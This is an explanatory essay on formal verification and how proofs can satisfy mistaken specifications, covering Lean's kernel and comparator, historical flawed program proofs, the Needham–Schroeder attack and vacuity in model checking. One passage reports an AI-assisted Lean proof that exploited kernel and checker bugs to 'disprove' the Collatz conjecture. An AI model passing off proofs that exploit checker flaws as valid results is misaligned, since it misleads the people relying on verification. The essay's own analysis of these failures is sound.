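# Formally verified outputs that satisfy a mistaken specification

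## What a proof checker certifies and what it leaves unchecked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a hardware design or a piece of mathematics meets a precise requirement. The requirement is written as a *specification*, a sentence in a logical language with one exact meaning. A computer checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or the software that found it. Engineers have verified compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code this way, and mathematicians now use the same tools to check theorems, many of them with proofs that AI systems wrote. However, the check only compares an output with the specification, which may not match what its author meant.

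Two kinds of software do most of this checking. One is the *proof assistant*, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs so that a machine can check every step. The most relevant one here is Lean, created by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013. Most of Lean's code exists for convenience, such as expanding shorthand and searching for missing steps, and language models can now write whole proofs for it. Neither that code nor the models have to be right, because the result is a fully spelled-out proof that a small core, the *kernel*, checks and then accepts or rejects. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a course page from Peano Lab, describes this design as untrusted search over a tiny trusted base.

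A *model checker* takes a model of a system, which describes its possible states and the moves between them, and a property written in temporal logic, a language with operators for "always" and "eventually". For traffic lights, the property might be that the lights on two crossing roads are never green at the same time. The model checker checks every behaviour of the model and either confirms the property or produces a run that breaks it. The user doesn't need to supply a proof.

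To call an output "verified" is to claim that it satisfies a particular specification, given certain definitions and certain assumptions about the underlying system.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in ascending order". In symbols, if the program *f* turns an input list *x* into an output list *f*(*x*), the requirement reads:

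for every list *x*, and all positions *i* < *j* in *f*(*x*), the entry at *i* is at most the entry at *j*.

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets the requirement, because an empty list has no pair of entries that could be out of order. The proof takes a line or so, and a kernel will correctly accept it. Such a program is an *unintended solution* because it meets the specification but is useless to the person who asked.

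Some obvious repairs fail too. If the programmer adds that the output must have the same length as the input, a program that returns a row of zeros passes. If the programmer instead requires the output to contain every number in the input and no others, a program can turn [2, 2, 5] into [2, 5] and still pass. The missing clause is that the output must be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that every value occurs exactly as often in *f*(*x*) as in *x*. The empty-list program now fails on the input [3, 1, 2], since 3 occurs once in the input and not at all in the output. Because the specification covers every *x*, this one failure means that the program no longer has a valid proof.

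With both clauses, the specification fixes the answer, because a list of numbers has only one ascending rearrangement. But it still leaves out things the programmer would want, such as speed. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds an ascending one satisfies both clauses, yet for a list of 20 different numbers it may have to try about 2.4 quintillion of them, which would take about 77 years at a billion per second.

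### Where the meaning can go missing

The *intent* is what people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *informal statement* expresses that intent as a requirement or theorem in ordinary language. The *formal statement*, or specification, translates the informal statement into formal language, and the output is then produced from it. The proof checker checks only that the output satisfies the formal statement, not that either statement matches what it came from.

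In the sorting example, the fault could have entered at either of the earlier links. If the informal statement was "rearrange the list in ascending order", the word "rearrange" expressed the permutation clause, and whoever wrote the formula left it out. The formula is then not *faithful*, because it does not mean the same as the sentence it translates. This kind of error is called *misformalization*. If the written requirement was only "the output must be in ascending order", the formula is faithful but the requirement itself is incomplete, so comparing the two will not reveal the fault.

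The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* also separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. It then describes a series of increasingly strict checks, all of which address the first question. The most basic is the blue ticks in the editor, which show that the kernel has accepted a proof relative to whatever the file imports. A command that lists a theorem's axioms exposes gaps left in those imports, and lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel. The strictest check, comparator, is for proofs from a source that may be trying to cheat, a class in which the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the theorem in a separate trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it, and confirms that it proves that theorem and not a similar-looking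 one. For every check, the manual states in some form that the result is meaningful only if the formal statement is the right one. It lists human error in the trusted file as a risk that remains even after comparator has accepted a proof.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks four questions about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Spanish outlet Xataka reports these questions in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Software can do much of the checking for the last three.

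### Four ways for a specification to be wrong

Let *S* be the set of outputs that satisfy the formal statement and *I* the set of intended outputs. A successful check establishes that an output is in *S*. The user wants to know whether it is in *I*, but that follows only if *S* is contained in *I*, and the check provides no evidence about whether it is.

A specification is *too weak* when *S* has members outside *I*. These are the unintended solutions, such as the empty-list program. A specification is *too strong* when *I* has members outside *S*. For example, a specification for sorting a list of letters by date might require letters with the same date to keep their original order. If nobody cares about ties, this requirement rules out many good sorting programs. A specification can have both faults, for instance if it includes the clause about ties but omits the permutation clause.

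No output can meet a *contradictory* specification, so *S* is empty. Someone could accidentally make the sorting specification contradictory by requiring the output to be a strictly ascending permutation of the input. No rearrangement of [2, 2] is strictly ascending, so no program satisfies that specification for every list. If the contradiction is instead in the assumptions about the input, the specification applies to no inputs and every program passes, which is one form of a *vacuous pass*.

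Finally, a *wrong-subject* specification describes a different task. If the formula orders items alphabetically, then 10 comes before 9, and a program that satisfies the formula correctly sorts text. *S* and *I* then have no members in common, although both clauses of the specification look correct.

The same sets apply to theorems, where the outputs are proofs. *S* contains the proofs of the formal statement, and *I* contains the proofs that would establish what the mathematician meant. A formal statement that is slightly too strong is often false. For example, a theorem about "numbers" may tacitly mean positive numbers and fail at zero if the formal version includes it. Researchers have found several kinds of misstated theorems in the collections they use to test AI provers.

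When a specification is too strong or contradictory, good outputs fail and searches find nothing, so someone has a reason to re-examine it. There is no such warning when a specification is too weak or about the wrong thing.

### False assumptions about the environment

A verified program can also fail when its specification is correct, because every proof about a program relies on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and other software. For example, the proof of a sorting routine may assume that no other process alters the list while the routine is running. If one does, the result may come out in the wrong order even though the proof is valid.

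*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean together with proofs. One of its main theorems states that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged, but the lean-zip proofs cover the compression format as well. Another AI agent, which had seen none of the theorems, attacked the program with automated testing tools for about 19 hours and 105 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program and is assumed correct in every such proof.

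The agent also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, but nobody had stated any theorem about that part. Without a specification, *S* contains every possible program.

### A checker that accepts an invalid proof

Finally, the checker itself may be wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, then an open problem, produced with AI assistance. The proof had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the proof was invalid, and the kernel had omitted a check when handling one class of data-type definitions. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the bug was not specific to the Collatz conjecture. The Lean team posted a fix an hour after his report. De Moura classes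 the flaw as a programming mistake in the kernel; the logic that the kernel implements does not permit the step.

The safeguards around the kernel did not stop this proof either. Comparator relied on the same kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that the bug could get past Comparator. The proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, because of an unrelated bug that had already been fixed in nanoda's current version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, provided that people keep them up to date, since the false proof needed two separate flaws. That seems fair, though it is less reassuring given that a single proof exploited both.

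Patrick Hulin had already found another bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect comparator, and the team fixed it in the release described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists several more, one of which did affect comparator, as the Collatz bug had. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on an independent checker, had already observed that such bugs are rare and that ordinary tests miss them because they tend to involve errors the developer never considered.

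A proof checker can accept a false proof even when its kernel is sound. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, and in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. That disagreement was enough to "prove" Fermat's theorem in a few lines. In this case, the list of axioms exposed the trick because it showed that the proof depended on the compiler.

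Errors of this kind, unlike mistaken specifications, are detectable without knowing what was intended. Anyone can see that a proof of a contradiction is bad, and a second checker may well reject what the first accepted. By contrast, the proof that the empty-list program produces ascending output is valid, so additional checkers will accept it too.

According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by October Lean came with four kernels besides the official one. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, which the AI model Claude wrote under close human supervision. The specification for that proof requires everything con-leche accepts to have a model in set theory, which rules out an accepted proof of a contradiction as long as set theory itself is consistent. A kernel that rejected every proof would also meet this specification, just as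 an empty list counts as being in ascending order. Running con-leche provides the evidence that it is not such a kernel, since it checks all of Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean mathematics rests, in about 100 seconds.

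## Proved programs and protocols that were still wrong, 1969–1996

In 1969 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur published a short program that arranges text into lines, with an argument that it was correct. Naur had helped develop the method of proving programs by attaching assertions to points in the code (Brinch Hansen, 2002, *Nomination of Dr. Peter Naur for the ACM Turing Award*). Over the next sixteen years other researchers found faults in the program, in a corrected version with its own proof, and in two descriptions of the task.

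### Naur's text formatter

The input is a text whose words are separated by blanks or newline characters. *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements* (Meyer, 2018) quotes Naur's statement of the task, which has three rules. A line may break only where the input has a blank or a newline. No line may exceed a fixed limit of MAXPOS characters. The program must fill each line as far as possible within that limit.

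Naur's program collected each word in a buffer and printed it on reaching the next blank or newline. If the text ended without one, the program never printed the last word, so the input "stop here" lost "here". The program also had no explicit way to stop, and it sometimes printed extra blanks and line breaks at the beginning. Naur asserted in his argument that a blank or newline always came just before the first character in the buffer. For the first word of a text, this is true only if the text begins with a blank or newline, which the rules did not require.

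In 1971 Ralph London corrected one error in the program and proved several properties of the corrected version, in one of the earliest published proofs of a realistic program. Gerhart and Yelowitz (1976), in *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies*, pointed out that his version could still leave the last word in the buffer. London had proved that any words the program printed were printed correctly, but not that it printed every word, so a program that printed nothing would also have satisfied his claim about the output.

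Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, used Naur's program to argue for testing, at a time when many researchers considered proof the only real way to validate software. According to Colyer (2016), in *On formalism in specifications*, they found seven errors in the program, ranging from minor to serious. They attributed part of the trouble to the task statement. Naur's rules don't specify how the text should end, or whether two blanks in a row end one word or two. The rules are also impossible to follow for some inputs. If MAXPOS is 5, the word "proofs" doesn't fit on a line, and the program isn't allowed to break it. Any proof that a program meets the rules for every text must therefore contain a mistake.

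Goodenough and Gerhart replaced Naur's statement with one four times as long. Meyer (1985) found in it six of what he called the seven sins of the specifier. One was contradiction, because the new statement described the input as a stream of characters in one place and as a sequence of words in another, although a reader of Colyer's summary objected that an input can be both. Another was ambiguity. After an over-long word, the output had to match the input up to the point of the error, which could mean the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word.

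To remedy this, Meyer translated the requirement into mathematics and then back into English. Anyone who tries to prove that a solution exists soon has to decide what the program should do about over-long words. His English version is about twice as long as Naur's. In it, the output may differ from the input only by having a single blank or newline wherever the input has one or more. Any MAXPOS + 1 consecutive characters must include a newline, and the number of newlines must be as small as possible. If a word is too long, the program prints the text up to the limit and reports an error.

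Meyer's mathematical specification is much clearer, but it doesn't quite describe Naur's task. For the text "to be or" and a limit of five characters per line, Naur's rule about filling lines requires "to be" on the first line and "or" on the second. Meyer's version also allows "to" followed by "be or", because both layouts use one newline. Meyer calls his specification only one of several possibilities, so he may have accepted the difference. Still, proving that a program meets his version would not establish that it follows Naur's.

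### Errors in other published proofs

Gerhart and Yelowitz listed twelve cases of errors or confusing points in published algorithms, many of them used to teach the new methods of specifying and proving programs. Gerhart attached their paper to a 1976 report for NASA, *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*. They had noticed the errors in their ordinary reading, not through a systematic search, so the list cannot show how common such errors were.

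One case came from James King's 1969 thesis on an automatic program verifier. The task was to set a variable *J* to 0 if the number *A* is prime and to 1 if it is not. The program used a second variable, *I*, to try out possible divisors. King's formal version had two clauses:

- if *J* = 0, then no whole number from 2 to *A* − 1 divides *A*;
- if *J* = 1, then *I* divides *A*.

A program that sets *J* to 2 satisfies both clauses, because neither condition applies. A program that sets both *I* and *J* to 1 also satisfies them, but it classifies every number as non-prime, since 1 divides everything. A third program satisfies them by setting *J* to 0 and changing *A* to 1. To rule these out, the specification must also limit *J* to 0 and 1, require a divisor other than 1 and *A*, and keep *A* at its original value.

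King's own program did what he meant, so running it would not have exposed the fault. Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed another clue: the proof did not need the input condition that *A* is at least 2. They thought someone writing the proof by hand would probably have spotted this, but someone using a mechanical verifier might miss it unless the proof was inspected carefully.

Several sorting examples omitted the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input. A specification for searching a table let the program write the wanted item into the table and then report finding it. Gerhart had made a similar mistake in her thesis, where she proved the correctness of a program for magic squares, grids of numbers in which the rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. Absorbed in the difficult number theory, she forgot to require that the grid contain each of the numbers from 1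 to *N*² once, so a grid of zeros satisfied her specification. The authors later heard of a professor who had set the task as homework with the same omission and received the grid of zeros from one student.

Gerhart and Yelowitz concluded that most of the errors in proved programs were failures to define what to prove, but others had different causes. In one textbook example, the reasoning about a search loop was sound only if the computer stopped evaluating a condition as soon as the first half was false. With most PL/I compilers, the program evaluated both halves and tried to read past the end of the table. In William Wulf's program for listing primes, the proof did not distinguish the smallest number in a set from its position in the set, and the program went into an infinite loop at the first step. Simulating that step by hand revealed the problem.

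Their advice included an "absurd program test", in which the specifier looks for the shortest program that satisfies the specification, without starting from the intended solution. If that program is obviously useless, the specification is inadequate. The test takes little effort and would have caught the prime, search and magic-square errors. But it depends on someone thinking of the absurd program and on the fault being obvious when they see it, and nobody is likely to call the alternative layout of "to be or" absurd.

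### What critics of verification objected to

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on program proofs, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) were mostly concerned with how people come to trust proofs, not with mistaken specifications. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, restating it in their own terms, generalizing it and using it in other work, rather than by checking a long chain of formal steps. Errors come to light along the way. Proofs about programs, they argued, are too long and tedious for anyone to read or examine in this way. They concluded that verification was bound to fail as a source of confidence, and that no real system of any size would ever be verified.

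Two other objections in the paper do concern the specification. People start with an informal requirement and end with a formal program, so at some point they must take an informal step that no proof covers. The three were surprised that anyone disputed this, though they added that they would not reject verification on these grounds alone. They also argued that checking a program against a specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. In practice, programmers who hit a failure revise the program with the specification in view, or revise the specification in light of the program, and a shared misunderstanding can survive in both.

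They also gave practical reasons to expect trouble. The specification of a real system may be about as long as the system itself and may change every day. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 rates of pay.

In the letters that followed, a programmer with ten years' experience in numerical software agreed with the paper completely. Leonard Zettel, in a *Letter to the Editor*, suggested that programs written for people to read could serve as the elegant proofs praised in the paper. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport rejected the social account, replying that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. The paper still divides people. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a book of classic papers, a colleague of Lewis called the paper an overreach.

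The argument about unread proofs is weaker now because a proof checker can do the checking that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do, as the verified compilers and operating systems show. Their two points about specifications still stand, and they were also right about practice for a long time. Hoare (1996), one of the founders of program proof, conceded that proof had done little directly to make large programs reliable. He credited design reviews, testing, fixing errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering, though he thought formal methods helped programmers understand their work.

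In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) began with an incident in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when deciding how the system should respond. Smith argued that designers always work with a simplified model of the world. A correctness proof relates the program to a specification written in terms of that model. If the model omits the moon, the program can meet its specification and still raise the alarm. This objection is broader than Gerhart and Yelowitz's point about missing clauses, because it applies even when the designers wrote down everything they had thought of.

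In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical computer will behave. A proof can be conclusive if the program is treated as a set of instructions for an abstract machine, because those instructions work by definition. But when the same program runs on a physical computer, each statement about what an instruction does is an empirical claim, which a faulty chip can make false. This objection would hold even for a perfect specification, because it concerns the assumptions about the environment, as with the bug in Lean's runtime.

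Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), a group that included Gerhart, protested in the journal that had published Fetzer's article. The works they recommended for learning about the field included Avra Cohn's proofs about the Viper microprocessor. Cohn's position was close to Smith's and Fetzer's. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she wrote that a proof relates one description of a device to another, and that one cannot prove anything about the designers' intentions or the physical chip. By then the main disagreement was whether verifiers had ever claimed more than this, and whether a proof with such limits was worth the effort.

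### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

A security protocol, in which a few short messages have to work against an active opponent, gave the clearest example of how much depends on the stated goal. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that two users of an open network, here Alice and Bob, can use to confirm each other's identity. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can read it. Each user also invents a *nonce*, a random number for use in one run only. If Alice and Bob already know each other's public keys, three messages remain:

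| Message | Sender | Recipient | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob | *N*ₐ, "Alice" | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | *N*ₐ, *N*ᵦ | Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Bob | *N*ᵦ | Bob |

When Alice gets her nonce *N*ₐ back, she concludes that Bob is there, since only he could have read message 1. Bob concludes the same about Alice when he gets his nonce *N*ᵦ back. They can then use the two nonces as shared secrets.

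Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham himself analysed the protocol in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989). Their logic has formulas such as "Alice believes *X*", "Bob once said *X*" and "*X* is fresh", meaning that nobody used *X* in an earlier run. Under one rule, if Alice believes she and Bob share a secret, and she receives *X* combined with that secret, she may believe that Bob once said *X*. If she also believes *X* is fresh, she may conclude that Bob believes *X* now. From such rules they derived that Alice and Bob each end up believing that the other accepts the nonces as secrets between the two of them. They also found a weakness in the earlier messages that fetch the public keys, because neither user could tell whether those keys were current.

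The derivation depended on the participants being trustworthy. Burrows, Abadi and Needham said they were not trying to deal with a dishonest user or someone who gives secrets away. They also had to rewrite the messages before applying the rules. They turned message 2 into the statement that *N*ᵦ is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, although the real message consists of two numbers and does not name Bob.

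In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack on the protocol, 17 years after its first appearance. Suppose that Mallory is a registered user with her own key, and that Alice chooses to start a run with her:

| Step | Sender | Recipient | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Mallory | *N*ₐ, "Alice" | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | *N*ₐ, "Alice" | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Mallory, posing as Alice | *N*ₐ, *N*ᵦ | Alice |
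| 4 | Mallory | Alice | the message from step 3 | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Mallory | *N*ᵦ | Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | *N*ᵦ | Bob |

Mallory can't read Bob's reply at step 3, but Alice decrypts it for her. Alice expects two numbers from Mallory, the first of them *N*ₐ, and the reply matches. At the end Bob believes he has been talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both nonces. If Bob is a bank that accepts the nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can order a transfer from Alice's account. Mallory has broken no encryption, and Alice has followed the protocol exactly.

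The 1989 derivation assumed that people like Mallory keep secrets, so the attack does not refute it. But Alice and Bob wanted a protocol that worked on a network with dishonest users, and readers could easily take the analysis as evidence that this one did. Proofs about the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 later turned out to have left out a different kind of attack.

In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol using FDR* (1996), Lowe stated the goal in terms of what the users do. Bob may finish a run that appears to be with Alice only if Alice has taken part in a run with Bob. A matching condition covers Alice's view of Bob. Lowe modelled one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who can intercept and forge messages and also take part as an ordinary user. He checked this model with FDR, a model checker for communicating processes. The condition on Alice's view of Bob held, but the condition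 on Bob's view of Alice failed, and FDR produced a run that violates it.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to message 2. At step 4 Alice then finds Bob's name where she expects Mallory's, and she stops. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had included this name in their formula, but the real message lacked it. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in the small system. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one, still assuming that nobody can break the encryption.

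## Properties that pass for empty reasons, 1994–2010

Lowe had an attack to study because one of his conditions failed. When a condition holds, the engineer often learns only that it holds. During the 1990s, engineers using model checkers on hardware noticed that some properties held only because the situations they described never arose.

Such properties use temporal operators. A *run* of a system is an endless sequence of states, one for each step in time. At a given step, G *p* is true if *p* holds then and at every later step, and F *p* is true if *p* holds then or at some later step. Suppose that several devices share a data bus, and a circuit called an arbiter decides which of them may use it. An engineer might require every request for the bus to receive a grant eventually:

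G(request → F grant)

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If no device ever sends a request, the implication is true at every step, so the formula holds even if the engineer forgot to connect the wire that carries the grants.

In 1994 Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant named this problem *antecedent failure*, after the antecedent, or "if" part, of an implication. Later researchers used the broader term *vacuity*. Theorems with contradictory hypotheses hold for the same reason. A program that generates controllers can also produce one that satisfies the property by preventing requests.

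### First runs at IBM

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh worked on hardware verification at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote their 1997 estimate that 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new design. The IBM group added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of the circuit's surroundings).

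In the arbiter example, a design fault might keep the request line permanently low. An engineer might have written the property about the wrong signal, one that never changes. Or the model of the surrounding devices might never send a request. The last fault is the most serious because no other property checked with that model is tested on requests either.

The 20% figure is a rule of thumb from several years of work at one laboratory. It applies to first runs, so it doesn't show how many vacuous passes remained when a project ended.

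### Replacing one part at a time

The IBM group also gave the first formal definition. Suppose a formula φ holds in a model *M*. A part ψ of φ *does not affect* φ in *M* if φ still holds when ψ is replaced by any other formula. The formula φ holds *vacuously* in *M* if at least one of its parts does not affect it. In a system without requests, F grant is such a part, since the property would pass with any formula in its place.

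Nobody can try every possible replacement, but if ψ occurs only once in φ, one replacement is enough. The *polarity* of ψ determines which one. An occurrence is positive if it is under an even number of negations and negative if it is under an odd number. Since "request → F grant" means the same as "¬request or F grant", grant is positive and request is negative. Making a positive part true more often can only make the whole formula easier to satisfy, so replacing it with "false" makes the formula hardest to satisfy. For a negative part, "true" has this effect. If the formula still holds after that replacement, it would hold after any other.

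The IBM method covered a limited class of formulas, and in each implication or other two-sided expression it treated at most one side as interesting. In 2003 Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* to CTL\*, a much larger temporal logic, and to every part of a formula. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Run the model checker on φ, and continue only if φ holds.
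2. Choose a part ψ and work out its polarity.
3. Replace ψ by "false" if it is positive and by "true" if it is negative.
4. Run the model checker on the new formula. If it holds, φ held vacuously, because ψ made no difference.
5. Repeat for the other parts.

For the arbiter, two replacements are enough:

| Part | Polarity | Replacement | New formula | Meaning if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grant | positive | false | G(¬request) | No device ever sends a request |
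| request | negative | true | G F grant | Grants keep coming whether or not anyone asks |

In the first row, "F false" can never be true, so "request → F false" reduces to "¬request". The engineer doesn't have to test F grant separately, because if F grant makes no difference, neither does the signal inside it. Testing only the smallest parts is therefore enough, and it takes at most one extra run for each signal in the formula. A tool can usually do better by handling all the replacements in one pass and merging those that lead to the same set of states.

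The procedure is also useful when the new formula fails. If G(¬request) fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request. Because the original property holds in the model, this run must also contain the grant that follows. Researchers call such a run an *interesting witness*. The engineer can read it to see whether the arbiter responds as expected, which a plain "true" does not allow. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) argued that model checking should always include a vacuity check, especially when the tool produces neither a witness nor a counterexample.

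The second row of the table shows why engineers don't always welcome the results. Some arbiters offer the bus to each device in turn, whether or not the device has requested it. The request property holds vacuously in such a design because requests don't affect the grants, but the arbiter isn't faulty.

Ben-David, one of the four IBM authors, later took up this difficulty with Copty and colleagues in *Vacuity in practice*. They noted that in published studies the people verifying a system did not consider every vacuity a problem. Checking some definitions is also slow, so a user may wait a long time for a warning that does not interest her. The "always" of 1997 applied to a narrower definition, because the early IBM method tested one designated part of the formula, whereas the later ones report any part that does not affect the result. Ben-David and her colleagues returned to a form of antecedent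 failure, which is closer to the original complaint.

### Signals that occur more than once

The replacement test fails if a signal appears in the formula twice. For example, G(*p* → X *p*), where X means "at the next step", requires *p* to stay true once it has become true. The first *p* is negative and the second positive, so neither "true" nor "false" is the hardest replacement. The formula holds in every system whether both are replaced with "true" or both with "false". A tool that tried only these two values would report that *p* never matters, although many systems violate the property.

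The full definition, which allows any formula as a replacement, has a different problem. In a model that stays for ever in a single state where *p* is true, every step looks the same, so any formula is either true at all steps or false at all steps. G(*x* → X *x*) then holds for every formula *x*, and the property G(*p* → X *p*) counts as vacuous. If an unrelated signal *q* that switches on and off at alternate steps is added, replacing *p* with *q* gives a formula that fails, so the property is no longer vacuous, even though *p* behaves as before. Gurfinkel and Chechik use the same property to illustrate this weakness.

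In 2003 Roy Armoni and colleagues proposed a definition, *trace vacuity*, that does not depend on which other signals the model contains. They replace *p* with a new signal *x*, which may take any value at any step, and call the property vacuous only if it holds for every possible *x*. In the single-state model, *x* can be true at one step and false at the next, so G(*x* → X *x*) fails with or without *q*. To check a property about individual runs for trace vacuity, a tool can add *x* to the model as an unconstrained input and run the model checker as usual.

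Some properties concern the choices open to a system rather than its individual runs. One requires *p* to be true in all possible next states or false in all of them. If the model has only one possible next state, the property holds whatever *x* replaces *p*, so it is vacuous under Armoni's definition. If an engineer redraws the model with two identical copies of that state, the system behaves exactly as before, but *x* can be true in one copy and false in the other, so the property is no longer vacuous.

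Gurfinkel and Chechik removed this dependence as well. Under their definition, called *bisimulation vacuity* after the technical term for a step-for-step match between models, a property is vacuous only if it holds for every *x* in every model that matches the original in this way. This definition agrees with Armoni's for properties of individual runs, and with the original definition whenever the part in question occurs only once. Checking for bisimulation vacuity can take exponential time even for CTL, a widely used fragment of CTL\*. But Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that ordinary model checking is enough to detect a vacuous pass for properties that every run must satisfy, including the request property.

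They also considered properties that *fail* vacuously. F(request and F grant) requires that a request occur at some point and that a grant follow it. If the system never sends a request, the property fails regardless of the grant logic, so an engineer who looks for the bug there will waste her time.

### A requirement that a parked car satisfies

All these checks need a design and start only after the model checker has reported success. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues studied faults that a tool can find from the property alone. If replacing one part of a formula produces a logically equivalent formula, that part makes no difference in any system, so there is no need to wait for a design before correcting the formula.

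An extreme case is a property that no system could violate. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found one when they asked people who knew temporal logic to translate requirements from English. According to one requirement, a vehicle's speed had to go over 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and then stay above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

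F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20](speed > 100)),

where the numbers in brackets limit each operator to a stretch of time in seconds.

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its first half is false. That is enough to satisfy the formula, so a parked car passes. If the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, it is above 100 for the 20 seconds after the start, so the formula also holds. The respondent should have written "and" instead of an arrow.

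Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that first checks whether a requirement is always true or can never be true, then looks for clauses that add nothing to the others and for parts that make no difference. They also applied the idea to testing. If a requirement describes what the engine must do once the speed exceeds 100, a test drive that never exceeds 100 satisfies it vacuously, and the tool reports this to the engineer. Errors in the requirements were common in their user study. The tool could find many of them, but some were found only by testing the system itself.

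### Wrong properties and missing ones

A property can pass every vacuity test and still be the wrong one. Suppose the specification has one signal for all requests and another for all grants, and the arbiter gives the bus to device 2 whenever device 1 requests it. Requests occur, and grants occur only in response to them, so both formulas in the table fail and the property is not vacuous, yet device 1 never gets the bus. An arbiter that takes an hour to respond also passes. The sorting program that returns a row of zeros is a similar case, because its entries really are in ascending order.

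The set of properties may also be incomplete even if each one is correct. A vacuity check alters the property, but to look for gaps, researchers altered the model instead, a method called *mutation coverage*. The tool makes a small change to the model, such as flipping one signal in one state, and reruns the model checker on all the properties. If any property now fails, the specification covers that detail of the design; otherwise, no property depends on it.

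For the arbiter, the tool might delay a grant by one step. G(request → F grant) still passes, which should lead the engineer to notice that the specification sets no time limit. The tool might also switch the two grant wires, so that device 1 finally gets the bus when it asks. The property still passes because it does not specify which device receives the grant. In both cases the engineer has to decide whether to add a property, since some details of a design don't matter.

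This is only a partial solution. The changes start from the existing design, so they are unlikely to reveal a feature that both the design and the specification lack. If urgent requests ought to have priority but nobody built or specified this, flipping signals in the existing arbiter won't reveal the omission. Coverage can also be high when a requirement is wrong. If the designer and the specifier share a misunderstanding, the design satisfies the mistaken property, small changes to the design violate it, and the tool counts the changed parts as covered. De Millo and colleagues raised the same concern in 1979 when they asked for programs and specifications with independent origins.

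### Chip properties written by language models

Vacuity is more of a concern now that engineers use language models to draft properties for chips, because the properties take so little effort to produce. Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) reported in *LASA* that earlier systems of this kind often produced vacuous properties. None of the 11 earlier systems they listed for comparison checked for vacuity.

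Their own system, LASA, uses the language model GPT-4o to write security properties from a chip's documentation and design files. LASA discards vacuous properties using rules from the research described above, including the true-or-false replacement test. GPT-4o then translates the remaining properties into the assertion language that hardware engineers use, and a commercial model checker tests them against the design.

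The model checker also measures coverage in several ways. One measure traces which logic can influence a property. Another finds the smallest set of design elements that the property's truth depends on, which serves much the same purpose as mutation without changing the design. If coverage is below a set threshold, LASA prompts the language model for more properties.

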